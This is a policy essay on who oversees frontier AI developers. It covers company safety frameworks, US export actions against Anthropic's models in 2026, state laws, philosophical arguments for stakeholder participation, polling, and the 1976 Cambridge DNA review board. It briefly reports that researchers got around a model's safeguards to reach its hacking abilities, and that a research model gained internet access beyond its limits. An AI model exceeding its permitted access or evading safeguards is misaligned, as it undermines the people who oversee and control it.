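# Stakeholder Oversight of Frontier AI Developers: The Case for Broader Participation

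## Who decides what frontier AI developers do now?

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write software, analyse scientific data and carry out long tasks without a person directing each step. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) describe these as the most capable foundation models, a wider class of models that take large amounts of data and computing power to build and that other firms put to many uses. The list of frontier developers changes as the technology advances. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the Center for American Progress, a think tank, counts OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as the clear leaders. It says Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft also build frontier models in the United States, as do DeepSeek and Moonshot AI in China.

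Frontier AI developers make six decisions that affect many people besides their customers: whether to start or continue a training run (the long computation that produces a model), whether to use the model internally, whether to release it, what values it should follow, how much risk is acceptable, and how fast to move on to the next model. A few executives make most of these decisions. Boards review some of them, investors press the companies on pace, and since June 2026 the US government has shown that it can undo a release. Everyone else can only read what the companies choose or are required to publish, and raise objections.

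### Inside the company

Training is the first stage and the one outsiders can influence least. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary rulebook for catastrophic risks, the chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decisions on development and deployment. They then report their decisions to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose directors. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group made recommendations, the company's leadership approved or rejected them, and a board committee oversaw the result. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI began rewriting those rules in August 2026 after its Astra model came close to the "critical" threshold for hacking ability.

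A developer can stop its own training runs. OpenAI halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access, and describes its new controls in *Managing frontier AI risk*. It has also argued, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) continues. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) write in *Who Can Say No?* that at most laboratories an outsider can ask, warn or publish, but cannot stop anything.

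Executives also decide how a model is used inside the company. This gets less public attention than release, though a model can do much of the research for its successor before any customer sees it. OpenAI now requires a review before staff can use a model outside research. Anthropic promises to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses risks well beyond those it has already analysed, either from misaligned behaviour or from automated research. The public may therefore learn of such a model after the company has started using it, and Anthropic itself judges whether the risks are large enough to start the 30 days.

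More parties are involved in release than in any other decision. The same executives make it, but the safety committee of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation can halt a release, and the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) cites court testimony from the committee's chair that the committee has delayed some. Governments have also intervened at this stage, as the next part describes. Members of the public who think a release is unwise can say so and decline to use the product.

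A developer decides which values and rules to train its model to follow, and states them in a document called a model constitution. Anthropic publishes its own. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Microsoft's AI division published a code of conduct for its models in September 2026 and took public comments on it for six weeks. Microsoft still decides what the code contains.

Frontier AI developers mostly decide for themselves what level of risk is acceptable, whereas regulators set that level for aircraft and drugs. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers severe harms, including any single incident in which a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. OpenAI sorts dangerous capabilities into tiers, tests its models against them, and judges for itself whether the risk left over after safeguards is acceptable, though it "may" consult outside experts.

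Anthropic has gone further and changed the standard itself. Until February 2026, it was committed to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. The current policy separates what the company plans to do regardless from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the recommendations on its own. It argues that if a careful developer pauses while others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace and the world may end up less safe. This is a serious argument, and Anthropic added a check on its use. When a decision to go ahead relies heavily on the claim that competitors' models already impose much of the risk, the board and the trust must both approve the risk report. A change to the policy itself needs the board's approval, after consultation with the trust, but not the agreement of anyone who would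 bear the risk.

Nobody controls the pace of the whole field. Each company can slow its own work but not the others', which Rosenbacke and colleagues consider the central problem. Investors and suppliers also constrain the companies. The same paper cites an estimate by The Information, a technology news outlet, that Anthropic entered computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, many of them lasting years. Rosenbacke and colleagues conclude that these financial commitments prevent the companies from slowing down. That is probably too strong, since OpenAI stopped its most advanced training for eleven days in September. But a short halt after a security failure costs far less than a year at half speed, which the contracts make very expensive. Outsiders can best influence the pace of the field through government.

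### What governments can do

The US federal government has modest formal power over frontier AI developers. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directs agencies to build a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models score high enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government select together. The order expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing.

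Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department took a much blunter step. It sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person, anywhere in the world, could have access to its Mythos and Fable models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The company could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched the newest models off for everybody that night, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), traces the letter to reports that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards and could reach their full hacking capabilities.

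The firm also says the letter stretched existing law. Commerce had never treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its source code or its weights (the numbers that training produces), as a controlled technology. It also treated remote use of a model as an export. Three of its own advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, suggest that it isn't one, and Congress was considering a bill to grant Commerce that power. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued to have the directive struck down.

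On 26 June, Commerce exempted certain trusted partners from the controls on Mythos. On 30 June, after Anthropic had added safeguards, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*. The government had not published its order when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* examined it. S&P Global (2026) reported that a senior Commerce official later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the move and that the law did not require them to.

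OpenAI initially limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request, then released it more widely after the administration gave what Axios called a green light on 8 July. The Center for American Progress argues from this sequence that the voluntary scheme is in effect a licensing system. It accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, but it worries about the government's discretion, because an administration that picks trusted partners in secret could give one political party early access to a powerful model and refuse the other.

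The description seems fair for the summer of 2026. One developer had just lost its best products because of a government letter, and the next one did as the government asked. It is hard to tell whether the system still works that way. The administration finished its testing framework in August but had not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The Information (November 2026), in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, found that the administration was still withholding details two months later. Six companies also signed a voluntary White House accord in September, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #83*. They have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by the end of December, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model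 safety'*.

The states have instead acted through published law. California's act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, protects whistleblowers and sets a 15-day deadline for reporting serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It places much the same requirements on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, but shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours and carries fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026). A similar Illinois law takes effect at the same time and will add a new requirement for a yearly independent audit in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026).

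These duties to disclose, report and undergo audit require a developer to write down its standard, but leave most of the content to the developer. OpenAI, for example, wrote its governance framework to satisfy requirements in California and the European Union, but set the framework's risk tiers itself.

The European Commission has stronger powers, which, unlike the Commerce letter, rest on a statute written for AI. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models itself, restrict their access to the European market, and fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web (August 2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*.

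So governments are the only outsiders that can stop a frontier developer. The American intervention concerned hacking and national security, not the values in a model constitution or the pace of training.

### Affected parties, oversight and the four rungs

An affected party, or stakeholder, is a person or group whose interests a developer's decisions affect, whether or not they own, work for or buy from the company. Examples include a translator who loses work to a model and a patient whose hospital has to shut down its computers after an attack that a model made easier, even if the patient has never used a chatbot.

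Oversight is the power to see what a developer does, question it, and correct or stop it. This definition follows the political scientist Mark Bovens's account of accountability, which Rost (2026) applies to AI in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*. His account requires information (somebody can observe the conduct), debate (the one in charge must justify it before a competent body) and judgment (that body can impose consequences). Rost finds all three in the US Food and Drug Administration's regulation of medical devices, where manufacturers submit evidence, advisory committees discuss it in public, and the agency can order a recall.

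Rost then adds a harder test from the philosopher Philip Pettit, which is whether the affected parties themselves can in practice challenge, review and override decisions about their lives. A competent regulator can pass the first test even if the people it protects lack this ability. Most of the dispute over broader participation is about the gap between the two tests.

A person can have one of four levels of say in a developer's decisions. At the lowest, people are informed of what the developer has decided or is about to decide. The second is consultation, where the developer asks for their views but makes the decision itself. The third is a seat at the table, where they join the discussion with the same papers as everyone else and a right to be heard, but the developer can still overrule them. The fourth is decision power, which is a vote, veto or other right that changes the outcome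 without the developer's consent. A single vote on a board of nine is closer to the third level than the fourth.

The same person can have different levels of influence over different decisions. They might be consulted about a model's values but told nothing about its training. Formal authority is also not enough on its own, and Rosenbacke and colleagues list information, independence and time alongside it. Someone who gets the test results the night before launch has little time to decide whether to use a veto.

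A hypothetical developer has a model that finds software flaws better than most specialists do, and plans to launch it in six weeks. A small town's water utility, which has no contract with the developer, runs its pumps on old control software that nobody has checked in years.

If the utility is only informed, its manager reads the published risk report, perhaps on launch day, and then calls her software supplier. The June executive order encourages early access to powerful models for local utilities, among others, and she could use such a model to look for the flaws herself. Early access would help her a good deal, but it would give her no more say over the launch date.

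Under consultation, a developer might write to utilities a month before a release to ask how it would affect them. If one utility replies that its repairs will take until spring, the developer can weigh that against a rival's expected launch and still release on the planned date.

If a representative of the utilities joined the release review, he could see the unpublished test results, notice that the testers never tried the model on industrial control systems, and ask why. The executives would have to answer him during the review. They could then order the extra test or release the model without it.

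If he has decision power, the developer can't launch the model without his signature. If he withholds it, the developer has to persuade him or wait until the pumps are repaired.

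## Why should anyone beyond developers and regulators have a say?

The manager of the water utility already has some protection. She can vote, write to her representative in Congress, and sue if an attack damages her pumps and she can show who was at fault. Philosophers and campaigners have given six main reasons why someone in her position should also have a say in what the developer does. Three concern what the developer owes her: a share in decisions that affect her, a right not to face grave risks without consent, and freedom from power that she cannot challenge. The other three are practical: she knows things the developer doesn't, the developer has too much money at stake to judge fairly, and AI may not last without public trust. Some of these reasons support giving her a vote, while others support only giving her a hearing. Several support strengthening the regulator just as well as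 they support giving her a role.

### A share in decisions that affect you

In *After the Revolution?* (1970), the political scientist Robert Dahl set out the principle that everyone affected by a government's decisions should have the right to take part in that government. If the principle also covers private decisions with large public effects, and if frontier AI developers' decisions have such effects, then the people affected should share in those decisions.

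Few people dispute that frontier AI has large effects, but it is harder to argue that everyone affected by a private decision should have a say in it. Robert Nozick argued against this idea in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) with an example about marriage. If four men propose to a woman, her choice will matter enormously to all four, yet nobody thinks the five of them should vote on it. A developer could claim the same right to decide what it does with its own computers and staff.

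Nozick's comparison with rejected suitors is weak where a decision puts strangers in danger. The suitors never had a right to what they lose, whereas a utility whose pumps fail loses something that belongs to it. The comparison is stronger for other effects. A translator whose customers switch to a model loses income, but market economies don't usually let people block a product because it competes with them. So whether someone affected by a decision should have a say also depends on whether they had a claim to what they lose.

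In *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), the political philosopher Robert Goodin identified a different problem. Whom a decision affects depends on what the voters decide, which depends on who the voters are, so nobody can list the voters until the vote is over. Suppose a developer must choose between releasing a model in March and waiting until autumn. If it waits, the utility repairs its pumps in time and is unharmed, so on a literal reading its manager had no claim to take part. Goodin's solution is to include everyone whom any possible outcome might affect. Since almost anything could be on the agenda, this would give almost everyone a vote on almost every question.

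Goodin accepted that the principle requires this, though he also considered second-best arrangements such as legal limits on what a group may do to outsiders. Following the principle would be unworkable for an AI company, because eight billion people can't vote on each training run. Dahl thought the principle less compelling than it first looks, and he weighed it against competence and the time participation takes.

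Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey proposed a more practical version in *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010), arguing that people should have power in proportion to their stake. Utilities and hospitals would then have a larger say than most people over the release of a model that is good at hacking, and a casual chatbot user would have very little. The rule is less helpful for risks to everybody's life, because everybody then has an equal and very large stake. Someone also has to measure the stakes, and a developer that did so would be choosing its own overseers. Still, proportionality answers the charge that the principle gives everyone a vote on everything. It supports a hearing for many people and stronger rights for those who face serious, foreseeable harm.

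### Consent to grave risk

The second argument is that nobody may impose a risk of grave harm on other people without their consent or authorisation from someone entitled to act for them. A similar rule forbids a surgeon to operate on a competent adult who refuses, even if the operation would probably help. Frontier AI development imposes a risk of grave harm without such consent or authorisation, so developers wrong the people exposed to it by going ahead, even if the harm never comes.

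AI companies themselves warn of some chance that their technology will cause human extinction, as Austin (2026) points out in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*. She also quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who said that "the world should accept some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits and people's freedom to use it. Austin objects that nobody elected Altman to make that choice.

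The main difficulty for the argument is that societies make trade-offs like Altman's all the time. Drivers put pedestrians at some risk without asking them. If every exposed person could refuse, nobody could drive, and a single objector could stop nearly any activity. In *The Ethics of Risk* (2013), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposes that a person may be exposed to a risk if it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to their advantage. Pedestrians benefit from ambulances and deliveries, and speed limits and compulsory insurance protect them.

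Frontier AI meets this test for some risks. A patient may gain from a better diagnosis and accept that the same technology makes fraud easier. After a century of accidents, insurers know what driving costs and can pay the victims. But no insurer could compensate people for a catastrophe that killed most of them. The argument is therefore strong for catastrophic risks and weak for the ordinary harms that come with any useful product.

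The argument also depends on what counts as authorisation, since individual consent from everyone on Earth is impossible. When a company wants to build a nuclear reactor, a public body empowered by the legislature decides whether to license it on behalf of the people who live nearby, including those who object. If such a licence is enough, the argument supports a licensing agency for frontier AI rather than a direct say for the people affected. The United States has no such agency, so American developers are taking the risk without individual consent or a public licence. A statute could fix that for Americans, but Congress has no authority to accept risks on behalf of anyone else.

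### Power that nobody can challenge

In *Republicanism* (1997), Philip Pettit describes a slave whose master is kind and never interferes with him. The slave is still unfree, because he can live as he likes only as long as the master allows it. Pettit calls this domination, which means that one party can interfere in another's life and the other has no control over whether it does. If domination is wrong even when the powerful behave well, and frontier developers hold this kind of power over outsiders, then outsiders need some means of controlling it, even if the developers have a perfect safety record.

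A developer could fairly reply that it is nothing like a slave owner to customers with good alternatives, since they can leave. The water utility has no such option because it was never a customer. The developer could also say that governments can already stop it, as the Commerce Department did to Anthropic in June, but Pettit's standard applies to governments too. He wants the public to control the state's power through known laws, published reasons and a chance to appeal, and Commerce's unpublished order offered little of that.

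Rost rated six AI governance arrangements against standards from political theory and found that the ability to challenge decisions was under strain more consistently than the ability to correct a system. The pattern is tentative because the ratings are one person's judgments. One case that shows the difference is COMPAS, a commercial program that some American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Wisconsin's Supreme Court restricted how judges may use it, so an authority can correct the system. But the defendant cannot inspect the program or dispute the data that go into it, and has only an ordinary appeal.

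Rost's remedy for that case, disclosure and a formal right to contest the result, also suits the argument from domination better than a vote does. People who can demand reasons, get an independent review and have a bad decision reversed no longer depend on the developer's goodwill. A veto could recreate that dependence. If the utilities' representative could block a worldwide launch without explaining himself, every hospital waiting for the model would depend on his goodwill instead.

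### Knowledge, bias and trust

John Dewey wrote in *The Public and Its Problems* (1927) that the person wearing a shoe knows best where it pinches, even if the shoemaker knows best how to mend it. Similarly, a developer needs to know how its decisions will affect people, and those people have some of that knowledge. They can supply it only if the developer asks and listens. A utility's manager, for instance, knows about her old control software, which the developer's testers may never have considered.

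In *Toward Representative AI Governance*, Rose (2026) divides the work much as Dewey did, with the public setting values and priorities and experts turning them into workable rules. In *AI needs public oversight, not just corporate control*, Daly (2026) applies the idea to schools and public agencies that buy AI systems. She wants them to publish a plain account of what data a system needs and who can suspend it, then give the people affected time to raise questions before anyone signs the contract.

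Rose also claims that regular public input produces better policy. His main example is Taiwan, where public trust rose from 9 per cent in 2014 to 70 per cent in 2020 after the government introduced new digital tools for consultation. But trust is different from good policy, and the rise may partly reflect a change of government and Taiwan's unusually good handling of the first months of Covid. The argument is still plausible without that example. It mostly supports consultation, since a developer can learn what people know without sharing the decision. It supports including outsiders in the decision only where they need to see unpublished test results before they can tell what is missing. Whether lay people can judge such results is a separate question.

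James Madison wrote in *Federalist* No. 10 that no man may judge his own cause, because his interest would bias his judgment. Frontier developers decide whether the risks of their own models are acceptable, and they gain a great deal from saying yes. Someone without that interest should therefore make the decision, or at least check it.

Commercial pressure doesn't determine everything developers do. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publicly called for a slower pace of development, as Hendrix (2026) recounts in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*. But developers still have a conflict of interest, and a judge who owns shares in one of the parties must step down even if she is sure she can be fair. Affected people have interests too. A translator, for example, may gain from a delay and a hospital from an early release. The conflict-of-interest argument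 therefore favours an independent judge, such as a regulator, a court or an auditor. It favours affected parties only if enough of them take part for their interests to offset each other.

Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, bases the case for public participation on trust. A social licence is the public's willingness to let an industry operate, as distinct from legal permission. Frazier argues that AI companies need this licence and will lose it if a few people whom the public sees as out of touch keep control of the technology. Giving the public a real role in writing model constitutions would, in Frazier's view, help companies keep it.

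In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 74 per cent of American adults had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and only 3 per cent had a lot. But people use products from companies they distrust. ChatGPT passed a billion monthly users in June, according to the political theorist Hélène Landemore, quoted in Gardels's *AI Needs Public Feedback At Scale Before It’s Too Late*. Distrust probably matters more where the public has some leverage, for instance when a company needs local permission for a data centre.

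This argument may appeal to executives more than the others do, because it offers them something. It is also the easiest to satisfy superficially, since a company that needs only trust can run an attractive consultation and ignore the answers, at least until people notice. Frazier himself warns against such token exercises, which he calls "participation washing". The arguments from consent and domination don't have this weakness, because feeling heard doesn't mean a person has authorised a risk or gained any power to challenge it.

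### Is elected government enough?

A defender of representative government can accept most of these arguments and still object to a wider role for affected parties. Citizens already choose people to weigh competing interests and pass laws, and each adult's vote counts the same. Seats for stakeholders tend to go to groups that are already well organised, and citizens can't vote out the utilities' representative. On this view, if AI law is too weak, legislators should strengthen it.

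Critics reply first that Congress is deadlocked. Austin argues that it has left a vacuum which the companies and the White House fill as they please. Frazier complained in June that Congress had passed nothing in response to Anthropic's Mythos model, not even a measure to strengthen the federal cybersecurity agency. This is a reasonable description of Congress, but California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have all passed laws on frontier AI. Some of the delay may also reflect real disagreement among voters. Balara (2025) reported in *Voters say go slow on AI development* that eight in ten respondents to a December 2025 Fox News poll wanted a careful approach to AI but agreed little on who should regulate it.

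Another reply is that the officials in charge favour speed. In September, President Trump rejected calls for a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI, wins", and Austin reports that he threatened companies with criminal and regulatory action if they tried to slow down. She also quotes an official of the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection and competition agency, as saying the country must win the race "absolutely". A regulator that wants more speed than some of the companies it regulates is a poor check on haste. But voters elected this president, and he is entitled to weigh competition with China heavily. His preference for speed makes the government unrepresentative only if the public disagrees and has no good way to make him listen.

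In Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), published on 29 September, 71 per cent preferred candidates who supported stricter guardrails on AI. Yet Labow (2026) reported in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* that only 23 per cent of adults trusted the Democrats more on AI and 21 per cent the Republicans, while 39 per cent said they could trust neither. Someone who trusts neither party on an issue has trouble expressing a view on it by voting for one of them.

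AI developers and their executives help choose the people who will write their rules by funding election campaigns. Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, ran for Congress this year. Gioino (2026), in *Give the American people a say in how AI develops*, reports that Leading the Future, a campaign fund whose donors include OpenAI's president, spent more than $7.6 million against him because of that law. Public First Action, which received $20 million from Anthropic, spent money supporting him. Bores lost, but industry money went to both sides and local voters had many other things to consider, so the result doesn't show that the industry bought the seat.

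Voters also care more about other issues. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports that a September poll for Who Decides, the advocacy group that Bores then founded, put AI last among 13 issues. Politicians can safely ignore a strong majority on an issue that hardly anyone votes on. This seems a better reason than deadlock for an extra channel, because it would still apply if Congress worked well. But it is also a problem for supporters of participation, since people who rank AI last may not want to spend their free time overseeing it.

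These replies give an elected legislature good reason to create rights to information, hearings and review for affected parties, though they don't give those parties a better claim to rule than the legislature has. A body set up by statute would share in the legislature's authority in a way that stakeholders chosen by a company could not.

### People who cannot vote

U.S. elections give people in other countries no say. ChatGPT has a billion monthly users, and about two-thirds of them would live outside the United States even if every American used it. When the Commerce Department barred foreigners from Anthropic's models, they had no vote for or against the officials responsible, and they had not agreed to the risks either.

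States often affect foreigners, for example by changing interest rates, and few people think this entitles those foreigners to a vote. But international law has long treated serious physical harm differently. After fumes from a smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, damaged farmland in Washington State, an arbitral tribunal held Canada responsible in 1941 and ordered controls on the smelter. The farmers had no vote in Canada, but their government could bring a claim. Treaties allowing similar claims could protect people from another country's AI companies, although compensation after a catastrophe would be of limited use.

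Landemore proposes that AI companies ask the public directly. They can put the same question to hundreds of millions of users within a week, and she thinks no government has the will or standing to run such an exercise alone. But the companies would still write the questions and make the decisions, so people in other countries could give their views without gaining any power over the outcome.

Future people can't answer a survey, but someone can be appointed to represent their interests. Under a 2015 law, Wales has a Future Generations Commissioner, who reviews how public bodies treat later generations and makes recommendations that they need not follow. A developer or a regulator could appoint someone similar. That person would have to guess what people not yet born would want, and delaying AI might harm them too, by postponing cures. Derek Parfit raised a further puzzle in *Reasons and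 Persons* (1984). Large decisions change who meets whom and therefore who is born, so a person who exists because of a decision may struggle to claim that it wronged her. A guardian for future people would have the strongest case against irreversible harms, since later generations, whoever they are, would presumably want some choices left to make.

### What Americans tell pollsters

Polls can test whether the public agrees with the pace that companies and officials have chosen. Hendrix compared five national polls from 2026.

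| Poll | Dates in 2026 | Sample and margin of error | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News | 23–26 January | 1,005 registered voters, ±3 points | Is the use of AI moving too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 59% too quickly, 33% about right, 6% too slowly |
| CBS News/YouGov | 16–18 September | 2,051 adults, ±2.5 points | What should US AI companies do about the speed of research and development? | 12% stop, 43% slow down, 37% keep the pace, 7% speed up |
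| Quinnipiac | 24–27 September | 1,202 adults, ±3.5 points | Should AI companies stop or slow down "until their safety can be evaluated", keep the pace or move faster? | 30% stop, 47% slow down, 14% keep the pace, 5% move faster |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | 2,140 adults, ±2.9 points | Is AI technology developing too fast, not fast enough or about right? | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% not fast enough |
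| The Economist/YouGov | 2–5 October | 1,381 registered voters, ±3.4 points | Is AI advancing too quickly or too slowly? | 71% too quickly, 21% about right, 1% too slowly |

Every poll found a majority in favour of caution, but the size of the majority depended heavily on the question. In polls taken about a week apart, 55 per cent of people told CBS they wanted to stop or slow AI development, and 77 per cent told Quinnipiac the same. Quinnipiac's question included a reason for stopping and a condition for starting again, and the CBS question included neither, which probably explains much of the gap. Support also varied by party, with 68 per cent of Democrats and 41 per cent of Republicans in the CBS poll wanting companies to slow down or stop.

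Support for regulation is at least as strong. In the same September survey, Quinnipiac University Poll found that 86 per cent supported requiring companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9 per cent opposed it. Gioino reports that 65 per cent, including 53 per cent of Republicans, thought the government had done "too little" to regulate AI in an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey of 1,330 adults, conducted between 17 February and 20 March (*AI Topline*). The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that mandatory safety and security standards were more popular than every alternative offered in a June survey of 1,007 likely voters. Austin cites a Wall Street Journal poll in which 57 per cent favoured immediate federal regulation and 63 per cent favoured a pause in AI development and data centre construction while safeguards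 were put in place. Those two figures deserve less weight because she gives no dates, sample or wording, and wording made a large difference to the other results.

All of this is support for slower development and firmer rules, which a competent regulator could deliver without giving anyone else a role. The poll for Bores's group, which surveyed 1,502 registered voters in September, came closest to asking who should decide. Gold reports that Democrats and Republicans agreed that the American public should decide the future of AI, "not billionaires in Silicon Valley", and that half of the voters thought AI was moving too fast. But an advocacy group paid for the poll, and choosing between the public and billionaires is easy. Asking voters to choose between the public and Congress or a panel of scientists would have been more revealing. Rose cites a survey in which Americans trusted independent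 experts more than either the government or the industry to set guardrails for AI, which suggests that many people would rather leave oversight to such experts than take part themselves.

Polls can also provide evidence about consent. The Quinnipiac results would be strong evidence against any developer's claim that the public had tacitly accepted the risks by using its products. But polls are limited evidence of informed consent, which requires that a person understand the risk, choose freely and be able to refuse. Most pollsters don't explain how likely a catastrophe is or what would be lost in a slowdown, and experts disagree about both.

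Pollsters can partly remedy respondents' lack of information. In the summer of 2025, the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation (2025) briefed 1,202 adults on AI before asking them about possible regulations. Many found the argument that regulation could harm innovation persuasive, but majorities in both parties still favoured all five congressional proposals it tested. These responses are better evidence of considered opinion than quick answers on the telephone. They still aren't consent, because a majority can't accept a grave risk on behalf of those who disagree, and nobody in the survey could later withdraw from the risk, as a patient can from a drug trial.

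## Can outsiders judge decisions that are technical, secret and fast?

The 1,202 adults whom the University of Maryland briefed in 2025 were choosing between broad policies, which is easier than judging a particular model. Suppose the developer in the earlier example asks the water utility's manager to help decide whether its model is ready for release. She has never read an AI safety test. The most important results describe how to break into computers, so the developer can't circulate them freely, and it wants to launch in six weeks. The developer could accept every argument for giving her a say and still doubt that she could judge the model well.

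### Facts and values

Lay people, however intelligent, usually can't tell a good safety test from a bad one. They have to rely on experts, so whoever picks the experts may in effect decide the outcome. If the experts disagree, a lay panel may side with the better speaker. Its approval would then give public authority to a decision its members didn't understand.

Only part of the decision is technical. Suppose testers estimate a 1 in 200 chance that criminals will use the model to shut down a regional hospital network, and expect the model to help engineers repair thousands of software flaws. Specialists are best placed to say whether the estimate should be 1 in 20 instead. Technical training doesn't settle whether a 1 in 200 risk is worth taking, or whether hospitals should bear it while software companies get most of the benefit. Claudia Chwalisz, founder of the democracy organisation DemocracyNext,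 makes much the same distinction as Rose does, in the organisation's *Public deliberation can’t be an afterthought in AI governance*.

In practice, facts and values are harder to separate. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that how much evidence a scientist should demand depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. A tester who declares a model safe after two weeks instead of eight has made such a value judgment, and lay people can reasonably question it even if they couldn't run the test. But they can't set a limit on risk without some grasp of the uncertainty. If estimates range from 1 in 20 to 1 in 2,000, somebody has to choose an estimate before anyone can tell whether the risk is within a limit of 1 in 500.

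Research on juries suggests that lay people can follow evidence reasonably well. For *The American Jury* (1966), Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel asked judges how they would have decided 3,576 criminal trials. The judges agreed with the jury in 78 per cent of cases, and disagreement was no more common when the evidence was difficult. Nobody knows who was right when they disagreed. Deciding whether a defendant committed a burglary is also easier than forecasting the effects of a new technology.

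In 2019, James Fishkin and colleagues brought more than 500 American voters together for a long weekend of deliberation, with balanced briefings, moderated small groups and experts to question. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (2021) reports that Democrats and Republicans moved closer together on policy, compared with a control group. In an experiment by David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie, residents of liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs discussed politics with others from their own city. *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007) reports that both sets of groups became more extreme. So the mix of members and the quality of the briefing matter a great deal, though a change of view doesn't prove that people have got closer to the truth.

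Expert panels have similar weaknesses. RAPS (2013), a professional society for regulatory specialists, describes a study of divided votes on a US panel that reviewed heart devices. Members assigned to speak later were more likely to be in the minority, which is hard to explain if evidence alone decided the votes.

AI may help lay members understand technical material. In *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, Weinberg (2026) suggests plain-language summaries that adjust to each person's background, but warns that members who receive different explanations may work from different facts. A panel overseeing an AI company would have another reason to be careful if the company's own model wrote the summaries.

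### The Cambridge review board

In 1976, the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, asked a group of residents to judge a dispute that divided Nobel prize winners. Biologists had recently learned to splice genes from one organism into another, a technique called recombinant DNA, and disagreed about how dangerous the results might be. Harvard wanted a laboratory for this work at P3, the third of four levels of physical containment, but some of its own biologists objected. In July, after two crowded hearings, the city council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on the riskier experiments, according to *Current Opinion*, an article from Science for the People, a left-wing scientists' group active in the dispute. The council later extended the moratorium.

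It also asked the city manager, James Sullivan, to set up the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board. In his letter for the City of Cambridge (1976), Sullivan explained that he had rejected a panel of scientists because he doubted he could find knowledgeable ones without fixed views. He had also rejected a mix of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens because he expected the two camps to spend their time trying to win over the neutrals. Instead, he appointed residents, including a former mayor, a structural engineer, a nun from a local hospital, a public health nurse and an infectious disease doctor. Accounts differ on whether the board had seven, eight or nine members. None had done biological research, according to Cambridge Day (2026), but several knew a good deal about health or public policy, and they were not a random sample of the city.

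The board could request reports from the safety committees at Harvard and MIT, see laboratory plans and, with Sullivan's approval, hire consultants. It met twice a week for about four months. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’* reports 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and 25 hours of deliberation.

The members unanimously recommended that the research go ahead under federal guidelines, with extra conditions. The most important condition required P3 experiments to use bacteria weakened so that they would rarely survive outside a laboratory. Dalton reported in *DNA, Eventually* that the board took this idea from a University of Michigan study. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biochemist who supported the research, thought the rule strict enough for experiments more dangerous than those it covered. But both he and George Wald, a colleague who opposed the research, praised the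 board's work.

The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, proposed a total ban instead. When that failed, he and the other eight councillors voted for the board's recommendations, Dalton wrote in *City Council Approves DNA Research*. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) prohibited the most hazardous experiments, set a fine of $200 a day for violations, and allowed the health commissioner to close an offending laboratory. It also created a standing Cambridge Biohazards Committee to review proposals and visit laboratories.

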